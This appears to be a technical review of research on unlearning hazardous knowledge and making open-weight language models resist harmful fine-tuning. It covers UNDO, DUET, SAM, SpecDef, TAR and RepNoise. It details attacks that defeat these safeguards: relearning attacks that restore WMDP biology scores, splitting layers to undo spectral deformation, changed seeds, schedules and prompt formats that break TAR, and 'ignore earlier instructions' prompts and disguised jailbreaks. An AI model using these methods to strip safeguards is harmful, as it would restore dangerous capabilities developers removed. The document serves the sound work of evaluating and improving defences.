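In the language task, Lee and colleagues attacked using only Korean text, the forget set, which may also have made UNDO look more robust than it was. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared attacks on several unlearning methods with TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, and found that a mixture of forget and retain data recovered the most for every method. A mixed attack might therefore have recovered more Korean from the UNDO model, though it might have done the same for the data-filtered model. This concern applies less to the arithmetic attacks, which included ordinary English text, and to the later attacks on WMDP knowledge, which mixed forget and retain data.

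### A weaker result on WMDP

UNDO was less successful when Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that Google had trained on two trillion tokens. They used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn the biology or cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, then ran UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise.

Unlearning was already difficult in this setting because, with the standard WMDP text, methods other than RMU could satisfy their training losses without much reducing the model's accuracy on the benchmark. Lee and colleagues suspected that a model could tell the forget and retain texts apart by their many differences unrelated to the dangerous subject. They had another language model rewrite both as questions and answers in the same format, which removed most of those differences.

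They then tried seven kinds of relearning attack, which varied the text, its format and its length, and sometimes shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning. They ran every attack on UNDO but only the most promising ones on all the other models, so any bias in the search favoured the other methods. Different methods failed against different attacks. RepNoise, for example, was relatively robust to some but much more vulnerable to attacks that began by shrinking the weights.

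UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and with this taken into account, UNDO was no longer clearly ahead of other methods, including SAM and RepNoise, which offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. In biology, no other method beat UNDO on both measures. In cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues describe it only as competitive.

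The researchers think the cause is undertraining. UNDO worked well with $\alpha = 0.6$ in the small models, but Gemma couldn't recover from that much damage with the amount of distillation they could run.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At a damage level of $\alpha = 0.6$, the Gemma model still performed at chance after distillation on 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the text in its original training. Recovery from the same level of damage took about 35% of the training data for the small language model.

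Lee and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. They varied $\alpha$, which shows that more damage is harder to repair, but not that more distillation text would repair it. A test would keep $\alpha$ fixed and increase the amount of text, to see whether MMLU recovers and the model stays hard to retrain.

A test might be feasible. The existing WMDP runs took about seven hours each on one high-end GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of text, distilling on 35% of Gemma's training data, or 700 billion tokens, would take around 16,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot for a small research team but modest for a large AI company. A much smaller increase in text might show whether the trend is in the right direction.

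Besides undertraining, the choice of data is another possible explanation. Gemma's training data isn't public, so Lee and colleagues used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia articles and synthetic conversations. They acknowledge that the original data might have covered the model's abilities better. If poor coverage is the main problem, training on more of the same mixture wouldn't solve it.

The subjects may also be harder to separate. English and Korean text share few words, whereas a paper on vaccine design and a paper on making a virus more dangerous have a lot in common. A teacher that still understands vaccine design may reveal something about making viruses more dangerous. Longer distillation could then restore the MMLU score while also passing on more of the knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

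### What the teacher can still reveal

A student can learn dangerous knowledge from a teacher that still has it, even if the training text contains none. Lee and colleagues give the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret location, but a harmless sentence about the other location remains. When the teacher predicts the city in that sentence, it gives a high probability to both cities, so the student learns about both.

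For this reason, the researchers don't think a developer can skip unlearning and just filter the distillation text. In two preliminary experiments, filtering alone failed with TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, but worked better in the English and Korean setting. The difference makes sense if leakage depends on how closely the forget and retain material are related. It also means that the success of distillation in the language task may be weak evidence of how well it would work on subjects that overlap more.

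Unlearning the teacher first should reduce this problem, but it isn't clear by how much. The critic who questioned the labelling advantage argues that an RMU teacher may behave almost exactly like the original model except on text it recognises as forbidden. If it doesn't recognise the harmless sentence about the data centre as forbidden, it will still give a high probability to the secret city. Distilling an RMU model would then be little better than filtering the text and distilling the original. The critic is only about 60% confident in this prediction.

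The researchers disagree. They expect unlearning to change the teacher's probabilities slightly even on harmless text, and they think those small changes matter, but they say they haven't run experiments to test this. One could check this by measuring how much the teacher's predictions on harmless text reveal about the forgotten facts, perhaps using invented facts that the student could not have learned elsewhere.

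UNDO has a second possible source of leakage, the student's initial weights. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the student starts with three-quarters of the value of each weight in the suppressed model. If distillation left some of the old mechanisms in place, the capability could survive even if the teacher's outputs leaked nothing. Unlearn-and-Distill avoids this risk because its student starts from random weights.

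### DUET

Distillation can also start from a teacher that has only been prompted to forget. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) starts with a prompt that tells a language model to act as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. This works well until someone removes the prompt or tells the model to ignore it, so DUET trains a second copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were always there.

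The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with the prompt, and the student is a trainable copy without it. For each question $x$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_f \cup \mathcal{D}_r}\left[\sum_{i \in C_K} \ell\big(g^i_\theta(x),\; g^i_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{ic}} \oplus x)\big)\right]$$

where $x_{\text{ic}}$ is the prompt, $\oplus$ joins it to the question, and $g^i_\theta$ and $g^i_{\text{ref}}$ are the student's and teacher's logits for token $i$. The sum covers only $C_K$, the tokens with the highest teacher logits, usually the top 1,000, and only the first token of the answer. The distance $\ell$ is a Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large differences. The same loss applies to questions from the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$, since the prompt should hardly change the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

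DUET therefore needs very little training data. The Harry Potter experiment used 100 questions about the books and a small set of general questions, a little over 2,200 tokens in total. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was then scored out of 100 on how closely its answers to 500 test questions matched the correct ones. DUET lowered this score from 40.0 to 6.0, while MMLU stayed at 61.5%. UNDIAL lowered the score only to 29.1, and MMLU fell to 58.1%. On WMDP biology, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4%, while the model's MMLU score rose slightly.

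When Zhong and colleagues replaced the prompted teacher with one unlearned by gradient ascent, the student forgot less about Harry Potter and lost much more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Combining several teachers gave worse results than using one good prompt. These results support Lee and colleagues' view that a student inherits its teacher's faults, although the two groups' methods differ in almost every other respect.

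Zhong and colleagues tested DUET's robustness by changing the user's prompts. When they told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the prompted teacher's score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost back to that of the original model, while the DUET student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. DUET also reduced recall when the researchers asked the model to continue a passage instead of answering questions, although it worked better after training on that format. Jailbreaks that disguised requests as academic research or fan fiction succeeded more often. The DUET model revealed the target information in 35.6% of these attempts, the lowest rate among four unlearning methods.

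None of these tests changes the model's weights, so they can't show whether DUET survives fine-tuning. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, a student that started with all the original weights and learned to match a data-filtered model's outputs relearned quickly. A DUET student also starts with all the original weights and learns to match new outputs, so it may relearn quickly too. DUET's teacher is also easier to copy, since it still has all the knowledge and just doesn't use it in its answers.

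The WMDP results are hard to interpret for a related reason. DUET prompts the cybersecurity teacher to refuse every question about the subject, then trains the student on the first token of that refusal. A student that has learned to start with a refusal could score close to chance on a multiple-choice test even if it retains the knowledge being tested.

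## Weight distance, flatness and gradient size as causes of slow relearning

Lee and colleagues traced fast relearning to a student's starting weights but did not identify which property of those weights was responsible. Researchers have investigated whether the cause is how far unlearning moves the weights, how flat the loss is around them, or how large the attacker's gradients are.

### Recovery from the retain set alone

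Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Their main model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 aeroplane images, a tenth of that class.

The experiment used atypical pictures because accuracy on ordinary ones can't show whether unlearning worked. A classifier usually recognises a picture of an ordinary aeroplane even if it never trained on that picture. The data-filtered model classified slightly less than half of the atypical pictures correctly.

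Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on the forget set to around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set, with no pictures from the forget set, and accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning did not change the data-filtered model's accuracy. The retain set still contained 4,500 other aeroplanes, but training on these didn't teach the data-filtered model to recognise the atypical ones, so the information must have been in the unlearned models' weights.

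The most vulnerable methods were random relabelling, SCRUB (which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's) and Circuit Breakers (which, like RMU, acts on activations). The ranking was the same when the forget set consisted of atypical pictures from all ten classes. Adding TAR's simulated attacks as a second stage did not make these classifiers more resistant.

Recovery was weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with pictures the model had never trained on. If language models behave the same way, recovery may depend on whether the attacker's text was in the original training data. That could be one reason papers disagree about whether unrelated text brings knowledge back.

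### Distance and connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods left the weights too close to their original values. They measured the Euclidean distance $\lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_2$ and found that random relabelling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers barely moved the weights. Two methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights moved them further and resisted relearning better. Fine-tuning on the retain set without shrinking the weights didn't unlearn the forget set.

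Their other measure was linear mode connectivity. It follows a straight line between the two sets of weights,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and checks the accuracy of the model at each point. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them. The data-filtered model had a barrier between it and the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. So did the two methods that shrink the weights, but SCRUB had none.

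These findings led to three new methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by fine-tuning on the retain set. This is close to UNDO, which also forces the weights away from the original. Weight Dist Reg makes distance part of the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards distance. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) tries to build a barrier instead. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights while keeping the loss on the retain set low at the current weights.

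Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT produced the largest barrier but moved the weights a relatively short distance, and it was less effective. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than connectivity does. Applying either Weight Dist Reg or CBFT after another unlearning method made the model more robust, except when the first method was Weight Distortion, which was already resistant.

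The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Weight distance alone can't cause resistance, because renumbering a network's hidden units and rearranging the connections to match would move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes or how fast it relearns. This would usually also put a loss barrier on the straight line between the old and new weights. Distance is a useful sign of resistance only when training has produced it by changing how the network works.

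### Sharpness-aware minimization

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, proposed using SAM for unlearning, on the grounds that a relearning attack is a change $\delta$ to the weights. The defender can look for weights where the forget loss stays low even after the worst small change:

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

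Here $\ell_f$ is a loss that is low when the model has forgotten, $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ balances them. The perturbation radius $\rho$ limits the size of the change.

Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over short distances. The worst change is then a step of length $\rho$ directly uphill:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

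At each training step, the defender moves the weights by $\delta^*$, calculates the forget gradient there, and applies it to the weights before the move. TAR takes the same shortcut with a longer simulated attack. Putting $\delta^*$ back into the loss gives approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2$$

so SAM penalises the size of the gradient. Near the unlearned weights, the attacker then has only a gentle slope to follow.

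Fan and colleagues added SAM to three unlearning methods and tested them on Zephyr-7B. One of the methods was negative preference optimization (NPO), which is similar to DPO and trains a model to make the forget text less likely. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scores about 64%.

| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 samples, one pass | 60 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes |
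|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM helps in every comparison, and by a lot against the smallest attack. But relearning on 60 samples still recovers about three-quarters of what NPO with SAM had removed. Before the attack, the NPO and GradDiff models already score much lower on MMLU than the original model's 58%, so the most robust versions have lost much of their general knowledge. SAM does little for RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers while the attacker can change all of them. Applying the perturbation to more layers made RMU somewhat more robust.

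Besides SAM, Fan and colleagues tried four other changes to the defender's optimizer: averaging the loss over random perturbations, penalising the gradient or the curvature directly, and averaging the weights from different points in training. All four made NPO more robust, but none beat SAM overall. After three passes over 20 samples, their biology scores were between 48% and 58%, compared with 41% for SAM.

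A larger $\rho$ gives more protection against relearning but can damage knowledge the model should keep. On a benchmark about forgetting the Harry Potter books, a relearning attack raised NPO's score for reciting passages from 0 to 67.5. With SAM at $\rho = 0.001$, the score after the attack was 70.9, so SAM gave no protection against recitation. The score fell to 58.4 with $\rho = 0.01$ and to 53.0 with $\rho = 0.1$. Fan and colleagues' results show complete forgetting before the attack at every radius, although they say that the largest radius keeps the model from forgetting properly. The largest radius did reduce the score for knowledge the model should have kept, from 34.7 to 23.9.

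The radius is also tiny compared with what fine-tuning does. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size. Without a warm-up, its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. For seven billion weights and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the total distance is about

$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.84$$

which is more than 80 times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used. Full fine-tuning of this kind would leave the protected region on its first step. Any resistance after that depends on the loss staying flat further out, which SAM's objective doesn't require. Zloczower and colleagues list SAM among the defences that protect only a bounded region, and they found that its resistance eroded under longer training.

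### Two weights

A made-up network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, can illustrate why small gradients slow some attackers and not others. Its output is the product $ab$, the right answer is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-ab)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1-ab)\,a$$

so each weight learns at a speed set by the other.

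Suppose one unlearned model has the weights (0, 1) and another has (0.01, 0.01). Both outputs are close to zero, so testing outputs would hardly distinguish the models. The table shows how many steps each needs to reach an output of 0.9. In the last column, the optimizer ignores the size of the gradient and moves each weight by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the loss, roughly as Adam does.

| Starting weights | Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | Gradient descent, step size 0.5 | Fixed moves of 0.1 |
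|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 59 | 13 | 10 |

In the first model, unlearning has switched off $a$ but left $b$ intact, so $a$ has a large gradient and recovers at once. In the second, both gradients are only about 0.01. The weights are also tiny, and each step at first increases them by only about 10%, so the output takes 37 steps to reach 0.1.

The second model is also 1.7 times as far from the nearest weights that give the right answer, at a distance of 1.40 compared with 0.82 for the first. With moves of fixed length it needs 1.7 times as many steps, about what the distance alone would suggest. With gradient descent at step size 0.1 it needs four times as many, and the additional increase comes from its small gradients. A defence that works by shrinking gradients would therefore look strong against plain gradient descent but lose much of its effect against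 an optimizer that rescales them. A larger step size has a similar effect, as the middle column shows.

The attacker could also keep the optimizer and step size but rescale the weights. Dividing $a$ by 100 and multiplying $b$ by 100 turns (0.01, 0.01) into (0.0001, 1). The output stays the same, but gradient descent at step size 0.1 now needs only 15 steps.

Real models are far more complicated, but their resistance also depends heavily on the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Adam at several learning rates. The table gives the number of steps needed to bring WMDP biology accuracy above 60%, or the final accuracy where 510 steps weren't enough.

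| Defence | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached (56%) | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached (47%) | 40 | 33 |
| NPO | not reached (51%) | 66 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | not reached (46%) | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks almost untouched after 510 steps, but at the highest it fails in 66. Adding SAM to NPO delays relearning by only a few steps at the middle rate, and its advantage at the highest rate is within the variation between runs. These results show that testing one learning rate is not enough to tell slow relearning from a badly chosen attack. They don't prove that these defences work by shrinking gradients, since Adam already corrects for much of that.

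### Making the loss steeper

An attacker can raise the learning rate only so far. In the two-weight network, gradient descent can't settle on the right answer at any step size above 1, because each update overshoots. The limit is lower where curvature is higher, meaning that the gradient changes more quickly as the weights move.

Rosati and colleagues want to make curvature so high that every useful learning rate overshoots. Their starting point is a standard result about the fastest method that uses only gradients. For a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), it guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ after about

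$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ are the released weights, and $\theta_*$ are the weights the attacker is trying to reach. The defender could thus increase the distance or the curvature. A third option is to trap the attacker in a poor local minimum, as MLAC may do. Rosati and colleagues reject this because such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and because adding noise to training can escape them.

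They also consider distance a weak defence for large models, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and earlier attempts to increase the distance through gradient ascent didn't work. Siddiqui and colleagues' results don't really contradict this. They could repair a small classifier by fine-tuning it on nearly all its original training data, but it still lost accuracy. Repairing a large language model that had been moved equally far would take much more compute.

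SAM and curvature control seem to change the loss in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues flatten the loss so that the attacker has little slope to follow, but Rosati and colleagues point out that a flatter loss also lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. Their table is consistent with this objection, although they acknowledge that more selective flattening might help.

Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), acts on singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. They prove that the largest curvature is at least as big as a product that includes the largest singular value of a weight matrix, so enlarging that value raises the curvature, provided the other factors in the product aren't too small.

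SpecDef first splits a weight matrix into its singular values $\Sigma$ and two rotations, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. It multiplies the largest singular values by a huge number $\alpha$, which gives $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

$$\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}}_{\text{extra layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}}_{\text{stretched layer}} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

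The two layers together compute what the original layer did, so the model behaves as before. In most experiments, the researchers stretched 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, benchmark scores changed by no more than one point. The procedure takes seconds and needs no training.

With SpecDef at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, a relearning attack on an unlearned Llama model broke down within about ten steps at all five learning rates tested. Rosati and colleagues define breakdown as a doubling of the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most of the WMDP biology scores were then around 20%, below chance, so the attacks had wrecked the model. Without SpecDef, the same model passed 60% after 20 to 120 steps.

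A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. Muon, an optimizer that adjusts for the geometry of weight matrices, needed 316 steps on average to pass 60% on the unprotected model at its highest learning rate. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ it needed 140, although the runs varied widely. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, Muon failed at every learning rate. In the two-weight example, changing (0.01, 0.01) to (0.0001, 1) also left the output unchanged and enlarged one of the gradients, which shows how a speed-up can happen. The formula for $k$ only gives a number of steps that is enough in the worst case, so a larger $L$ doesn't guarantee slower training.

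SpecDef also hinders all fine-tuning, harmful or not, so a developer who wants customers to adapt a model could not use it. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues describe an earlier form of the approach as a lock on all training and compare it with digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music. SpecDef isn't a form of unlearning, because it removes none of the model's knowledge.

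### Undoing the lock

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who notices the extra layers can combine them with the layers they cancel. Disguising the extra layers better might prevent that, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack would still work. If the largest singular value in a network with $n$ layers is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. For example, the attacker could replace one layer that stretches its input by a million with three that each stretch it by 100 and together do the same thing.

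The number of layers the attacker must add to restore relearning grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, which favours the attacker. In a test with one deformed layer in Llama-3.1-8B, one added layer was enough at a multiplier of $\alpha = 10^5$. The attacker needed two at $10^6$ and three at $10^9$.

Deforming the whole network means the attack requires more compute. On SmolLM2, a chat model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef required about four times as many parameters at $\alpha = 10^5$ and ten times as many at $10^7$. The largest version had 4.99 billion parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might stop someone with a single small GPU, but not a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental loss of safeguards, not for stopping a determined attacker.

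They also prove that, for networks whose inputs and activation functions are suitably bounded, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. From this they conclude that any defence that relies on slowing the attacker's convergence is open to the same attack. That seems too broad if it includes defences that remove knowledge, because splitting layers restores the normal speed of training but can't restore information that is no longer in the weights. For example, a model trained on filtered data is also slow to learn the missing material, and splitting its layers wouldn't fix that.

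*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method that falls between the two. It repeatedly blends the current weights with random ones, much as UNDO does once, to raise the weights' condition number. This is the ratio between their largest and smallest singular values, and it is usually higher in a new network than in a trained one. After enough rounds, the weights resemble those of a network that has never been trained. An attacker might correct the poor conditioning by adding layers, but would still have to relearn whatever the blending had erased.

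## Repeating the attacks with other seeds, schedules and optimizers

A defence whose strength depends on the learning rate is easy to overestimate, especially when the researchers who built it also choose the attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-attacked the RepNoise and TAR models released by their developers. They left out methods that neither team had claimed to resist, such as deleting selected weights. Nearly all their attacks were fine-tuning runs like those in the original papers, with one or two details changed.

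The RepNoise model is a version of Llama-2-7B-chat, scored from 0 to 1 on how harmful its answers are. The TAR model is the biology version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored on its accuracy on WMDP biology. TAR's developers released this model twice, and Qi and colleagues mostly used the second release, v2, at the developers' request.

### Shuffled data

The order of training examples affects a model's final weights. RepNoise's original test code kept that order fixed and always chose the model's most probable next word, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published scores this way. They then turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times with different seeds, otherwise keeping the code, data and settings the same.

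At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The RepNoise paper had reported scores of 0.11 and 0.12 at the highest rate, compared with about 0.74 for the undefended model. Those scores fall within the wide range of the new runs, so they weren't wrong, but each came from a single run. RepNoise's developers had already found that two of three seeds removed the protection. The new runs used the same protected model and changed only the order of the attacker's data.

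TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, all of which fine-tune on forget text. In the original tests, two of them had left the model's accuracy at chance and the third had raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%.

The attackers' text was ordinary biology prose with no multiple-choice questions. A model that had only relearned to answer with a letter would score about 25%, so these models must have contained many of the answers after the attack. But the forget text could have supplied some of those answers, so these runs can't show how much knowledge the model contained before the attack.

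A little probability shows why one run says so little. If an attack succeeds in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five will usually fail in a single test, but it has a 67% chance of working at least once in five tests. Five failures in a row still can't rule out a 45% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate above 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

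Averaging over seeds hides the same risk. If two runs reach 25% and a third reaches 60%, the average is 37%. That looks like partial resistance, but the attacker would keep the third model.

Zhang's MIT thesis on TAR, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found the same inconsistency. It covers both full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA. TAR made the model more resistant than one with no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one initialization and fail from another. LoRA adds a source of randomness because some of its added matrices normally start with random values. Zhang regards even one success as a critical risk, which seems right for published weights, since whoever gets the successful run can copy the resulting model.

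### A standard trainer

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own trainer, the software that runs fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues replaced these with a widely used one from Hugging Face. With it, attacks on both defenses succeeded more consistently, and the model defended with RepNoise became as vulnerable as the undefended one.

RepNoise may have appeared to resist fine-tuning partly because of a mistake in the original training code. Fine-tuning on questions and answers usually calculates the loss only on the answers. The RepNoise code calculated it on every token, including the question and the padding added to make all the texts in a batch the same length. Some of each update therefore went into predicting padding, which weakened the attack and would make any defence look stronger.

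The change in trainer may not explain the whole difference, because the new code also sampled the model's answers at random, whereas the old code always took the most probable word. But RepNoise no longer had an advantage over the undefended model when both were run with the new code.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used for both the defence and the attack. They built new attack and test sets that did not overlap with each other or with the defensive training data. The defended and undefended models again did not differ significantly. Because this test used the new trainer, it doesn't measure how much the overlap affected the original scores.

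### A slower start

Qi and colleagues lengthened the short warm-up in one of the three TAR attacks and then let the learning rate decline gradually instead of holding it constant. They kept the same text, optimizer, batch size and number of steps, and they estimated that the attack needed the same amount of computation. The original version's results had varied widely from run to run, and it had sometimes failed, but the new version consistently recovered most of the model's WMDP score.

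Qi and colleagues chose this change after looking at how TAR resisted the original attacks. In the first few steps, the gradients became extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the whole model, which would explain why some attacked models stayed near 25%. With the slower start, the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

Their explanation is probably slightly wrong, because the attacks used AdamW, which rescales gradients as Adam does, so very large gradients don't produce equally large updates. More likely, the loss around TAR's weights is so steep that even a normal-sized step overshoots. Smaller first steps would help in either case. This also fits Tamirisa and colleagues' own finding that a much lower learning rate worked better against TAR.

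If this is how TAR works, some of its low scores after attacks come from broken models rather than missing knowledge. Someone who regularly fine-tunes models might also use a longer warm-up without knowing anything about TAR.

Qi and colleagues also repeated the LoRA attack and confirmed that it largely broke TAR, as the developers had reported. They object that the first version of the TAR paper averaged this result over 28 attacks on biology, only two of which used LoRA. If those two attacks raise a model's score from 25% to 68% and the others have no effect, the average rises by only about three points.

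### Training on harmless text

Fine-tuning on text without the forgotten material is a better test of what knowledge remained in the model. Qi and colleagues used the slower schedule with TAR's retain text, and the model again recovered most of its WMDP biology score with both trainers. In the TAR paper, attacks with the same text had left the model at 24%. Those attacks had half as many steps and no warm-up, so they probably failed more because of how they trained the model than because of the text.

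Qi and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the retain text as irrelevant to bioweapons knowledge. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, the forget and retain texts came from one collection of biology passages, which a language model had sorted. The 7,558 passages about cell biology became forget text and the other 42,426 became retain text, which could easily include some virology. It's still hard to believe that a short run on the retain text taught the model nearly all the biology that WMDP tests.

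Scores in the other two subjects make that even less likely. With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning the biology model on biology text also restored its accuracy on WMDP chemistry and cybersecurity. Biology text doesn't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must have been in the weights already. TAR's training hadn't targeted cybersecurity in this model, so fine-tuning seems to have repaired general damage. Some of the recovery in biology may have happened the same way, which would mean that the biology knowledge had survived too.

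Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise by fine-tuning separately on two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set used only harmless requests to teach the model to act as an assistant that always obeys. The other contained ordinary instructions that earlier research had selected by comparing models' internal representations. Fine-tuning on either set restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The attacks made many passes over the examples, but they used more compute than the smallest attack in the RepNoise paper and less than the largest.

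The harmless examples couldn't have taught the model how to answer harmful questions, so this result is hard to reconcile with the RepNoise paper's claim that the method works by removing information about harmful representations. The result does agree with the paper's own probes, which showed that the resistant version had lost almost no information about harm.

### A different prompt

Changing the prompt can raise the score without any change to the weights. WMDP evaluations usually give the model a bare question and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues added Llama-3's usual chat formatting, a special token that marks the start of a text, or both. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology before any attack.

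| Model | Bare question | Chat formatting | Start token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| TAR v1 | 24.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| TAR v2 | 28.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

One extra token raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. With chat formatting, the model mostly wrote free-form answers that didn't begin with a letter, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human readers work out which option each answer supported. Both methods gave scores above 45%, even though unclear answers counted as wrong. The model had never lost this knowledge, but the format of the standard test made it fail.

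The undefended model's score changed even more, in the opposite direction, dropping from 71.1% to 50.2% when both kinds of formatting were present, even though its weights and knowledge were the same. A low score can therefore result from the question's format as well as from missing knowledge. A score well above chance is more informative, because a model can't reach it without knowing some of the answers.

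TAR v2 scores close to chance with all four prompts, an improvement over v1. Fine-tuning on retain text brought most of the score back, so the low scores don't show that v2 has lost the knowledge.

### Damage to the defended models

The TAR paper mainly used MMLU to check whether the model kept its other abilities. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests.

| Test | No defence | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
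|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests fulfilled) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

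The model's loss of ability looks moderate on MMLU, but the model could hardly do school mathematics. It often began an answer sensibly and then produced a jumble of words, code and characters from several languages. MMLU can't detect this kind of failure because the evaluator only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, so the model never has to write a sentence.

These figures use whichever of two prompt formats gave the better result. With the start token, v2 solved 0.1% of the mathematics problems and none of the programming tasks. The undefended model's scores on those tests differed by only a few points between the two formats.

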